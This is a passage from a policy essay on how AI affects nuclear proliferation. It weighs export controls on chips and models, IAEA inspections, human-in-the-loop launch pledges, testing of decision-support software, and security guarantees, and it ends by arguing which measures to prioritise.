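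Controls on chips affect bomb-making less directly. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and has changed the rules often. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Export limits make it harder to train the largest models, but running a finished model takes far less computing power, as does a surrogate model of one industrial process. China's main weapons laboratory was reportedly still obtaining restricted chips more than two decades after the United States first blacklisted it.

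The US government briefly planned to control exports of AI models too. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted open-weight ones. The Trump administration abandoned it that May. Allison and Herzog want to extend the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls, to open-weight models that a state could adapt for weapons work.

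That would be difficult because the arrangement exempts software already in the public domain, which includes published open-weight models. Its members also decide by consensus, and they include Russia but not China, where companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai release some of the strongest open-weight models. A control would have to apply before release and include China to have much effect. It could also hurt the IAEA's inspectors, who have good reason to want capable models they can run on their own computers because their data is confidential.

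### Access for inspectors

Even with AI's help, a state cannot build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, so controls on that material could limit the spread. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment makes this case in an essay published with the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Scientists on the Manhattan Project understood that the bomb had no single "secret" to protect, so governments concentrated on accounting for the few materials that can fuel one.

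The IAEA accounts for states' nuclear material, but it has wider access only where the Additional Protocol applies. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Syria have not, and as of late 2025 neither had Saudi Arabia. Iran applied the protocol for five years, stopped in February 2021, and suspended cooperation with the agency after the strikes of June 2025. Satellites can monitor a tunnel entrance, but inspectors have to go inside to measure the material. Although inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, at the end of the year they still could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

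Limited funding also constrains safeguards. The IAEA spends roughly €160 million a year from its regular budget on them, and for decades member states have let that budget grow little faster than inflation. The United States pays about a quarter of it, so the agency's funding depends partly on American politics. The agency also relies on voluntary contributions for much of its new equipment.

Allison and Herzog propose a Frontier Detection Acceleration Initiative that would bring together governments, their intelligence services, the IAEA, the nuclear test-ban organisation and technology companies. It would offer prizes and grants for inspection tools, pay for prototypes and put promising ones into service quickly. It would also employ teams to imagine how a state might use new technology to get a bomb, so that developers could fix gaps in detection before a crisis exposed them. Allison and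 Herzog also want the IAEA to review regularly whether to adopt methods such as AI anomaly detection or environmental sampling over wide areas. Groups of willing states would test the new tools first.

This seems the most useful of Allison and Herzog's proposals, and parts of it need no new treaty. Volunteers could test a tool in places where a mistake would not start an international dispute. But most tests would be at known sites in friendly countries, so a good result would be weak evidence that the tool works at hidden ones. Allison and Herzog also want inspectors to work more like a startup, which conflicts with the agency's need for evidence that suspicious governments will accept.

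Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. After finding that North Korea's declaration was false, the IAEA asked for a special inspection in 1993. North Korea refused and eventually built nuclear weapons.

### Human control over launch

The best-known promise about AI and nuclear weapons is to keep humans in control of decisions to use the weapons. It is meant to stop a machine from starting a nuclear war, so it doesn't affect any route to a first bomb. The United States said in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024 China and the United States jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision, and Pakistan has endorsed an international blueprint on military AI with similar language.

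That makes five of the nine nuclear-armed states. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found no clear official position from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea. A count of seven would have to include at least two of those four on the basis of newer or weaker statements. For example, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces has said that replacing a human in the decision is "currently impractical", which describes today's technology but does not promise to keep a human in the decision.

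States without nuclear weapons have also resisted the principle. The United States left it out of a 2023 declaration on military AI after some of these states' officials objected that it might legitimise nuclear use as long as a human ordered it. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems in December 2025. But *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that negotiators removed specific language on AI from the final draft at the 2026 NPT review conference.

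Even if all nine states made the pledge and kept it, biased threat assessments would remain. Suppose a leader would strike first only if the chance of an enemy attack were above 20 per cent. The intelligence software estimates it at 30 per cent, when a sound estimate would be 10. The leader reads the briefing, consults advisers and personally gives the order. This meets the pledge's requirement for human control, but the leader would not have ordered the strike without the software's error. Requiring a second person to approve the order would not help if both had read the same briefing.

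The same problem affects a government without nuclear weapons. If a forecast exaggerates a neighbour's intentions, officials may start a weapons programme, and a pledge about launching weapons doesn't cover that decision.

The word "informing" in the American commitment could be read to cover threat assessments. But Su and colleagues point out that no state has fully explained which actions humans must perform, and an official who skims a machine's summary is arguably still a human in the loop. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* also questions what human control means when leaders rely on AI assessments or have too little time to decide without them.

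The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct regular fail-safe reviews that cover AI. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent check that nuclear systems are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States conducted one in 2022, according to Su and colleagues. Reviewers could trace every place where AI affects the information that reaches a leader, which would address Shanahan's worry that leaders may not know when an assessment relies on AI. But each state would review itself, mostly in secret, so its rivals would have little reason to trust the result.

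### Testing the tools and the evidence

Defence ministries and intelligence agencies could also test the software that supports decisions. The Federation of American Scientists held a discussion with more than 60 specialists in February 2026 and drew up options for doing this. It suggests testing each tool for the job it will do, because a model can be very good at one task and unexpectedly poor at another. The tests would cover false alarms, attempts to deceive the software, and how well people perform when they use it. The federation also wants to stop tools from gradually being put to new uses without review. A tool approved for sorting images, for example, would need new tests and new permission before anyone used it to judge an enemy's intentions.

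Such tests would catch some of the faults already found in language models, such as advice that changes with the name of the country. They could not show that a forecast of nuclear attack is accurate, because there are too few cases to check it against. Testers should also measure whether a tool shortens deliberation. One participant in the discussion argued that the slowness of diplomacy can help prevent escalation, and a system that gives excellent answers very quickly might remove that delay.

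A shared standard for evidence would help when one government accuses another. More than 100 experts met at Asilomar, California, in April 2026, and the organisers later published seven principles. One, according to Herzog and colleagues, is that AI must not weaken existing standards for explaining a finding, testing its validity and showing where the data came from. Under this principle, a government citing an AI finding at the IAEA or the UN Security Council might have to disclose the method's error rate and let another laboratory repeat the analysis.

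Intelligence agencies will often refuse to do that because it could expose their sources. The standard would also restrain only a government that needs to convince somebody. The United States attacked Iran in 2026 even though its own officials gave conflicting accounts of the threat, and a rule about AI evidence would probably not have prevented the attack.

### Guarantees and regional agreements

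Controls on demand aim to reduce a state's desire for a nuclear weapon, so they work on every route to one, including legal hedging. The main control of this kind is a powerful ally's promise to protect the state.

South Korea is good evidence that security guarantees matter. After the United States withdrew a division of troops in 1971, doubt about the American guarantee encouraged President Park Chung-hee to begin a secret nuclear weapons programme and try to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned him that he was putting the alliance at risk, and fear of losing the guarantee altogether helped to stop the programme. The purchase collapsed in 1976.

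Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber (2014) found the same pattern across many countries: protected states were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Their result can't prove that promises of protection caused the restraint, because great powers choose whom to protect. Protection also doesn't always prevent proliferation. Britain and France both built nuclear weapons while they were American allies.

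Regional agreements have a good record, though mostly among states with no nuclear-armed enemy nearby. Five treaties ban nuclear weapons in Latin America, the South Pacific, South-East Asia, Africa and Central Asia, and no state has acquired one while a member. Argentina and Brazil are a harder test because both had the technology. But their rivalry had eased and civilians had replaced their military rulers before they agreed to mutual inspections, so the agreement probably helped preserve restraint that had already begun.

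The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is better evidence that an agreement can restrain a hostile state. Iran limited its enrichment in return for sanctions relief, and the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that it was within the main limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019, a year after the United States left the deal.

Su and colleagues describe growing uncertainty about American guarantees and expect that allies such as Japan may look for other ways to protect themselves. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s and received assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, but no promise of military defence. Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. For a hostile state like Iran, the equivalent of a guarantee would be a believable promise not to attack it, which is hard to offer after bombing the country during negotiations.

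### What should come first?

People who disagree about priorities are often disagreeing about what currently keeps the number of nuclear states low. The number of new ones over a period is roughly

attempts × chance that nobody stops the attempt × chance of technical success.

Guarantees reduce the first term, detection reduces the second, and restrictions on AI reduce the third. Because the terms multiply, cutting any one of them by a fifth cuts the product by a fifth. It is therefore more useful to compare which terms governments can change.

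The case for restricting AI is strongest if many programmes fail for technical reasons. Only three of the ten programmes Hymans counted between 1970 and 2012 had succeeded. If AI raised that to five in ten, the same number of attempts would produce two-thirds more nuclear states. But Hymans blames most of the failures on bad management, which AI is unlikely to fix. If Kemp is right that nearly any state could succeed with enough time, the chance of success is already close to one and restricting AI would do little to lower it.

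Allison and Herzog's priorities depend on how fast AI improves. They favour detection if progress is moderate. If it is very fast, they expect restrictions on AI and efforts to reduce demand for nuclear weapons to achieve more, because detection could not keep up. But their approach to very fast progress relies on controlling open-weight models, where governments currently have the least power. Without that control, limiting the spread would depend mostly on reducing demand.

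The argument that only demand matters is strong for South Korea and Japan. Both have advanced industries and accept inspections, so the world would probably learn quickly if either began to build a bomb. It is hard to imagine anyone bombing their plants to stop them, and their trust in the United States restrains them more than any filter or satellite does. The argument is much weaker for Iran, because no outside power is likely to protect it and inspectors urgently need to find its nuclear material.

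New money should therefore go first to inspections, and diplomatic effort to keeping security guarantees credible. Filters on closed models are worth keeping because they are fairly cheap and may stop a terrorist group, but governments should not count on them to stop another state. A president can repair or damage a guarantee in one speech, but a new inspection tool may need years of testing and negotiation before use, so work on detection has to start early.
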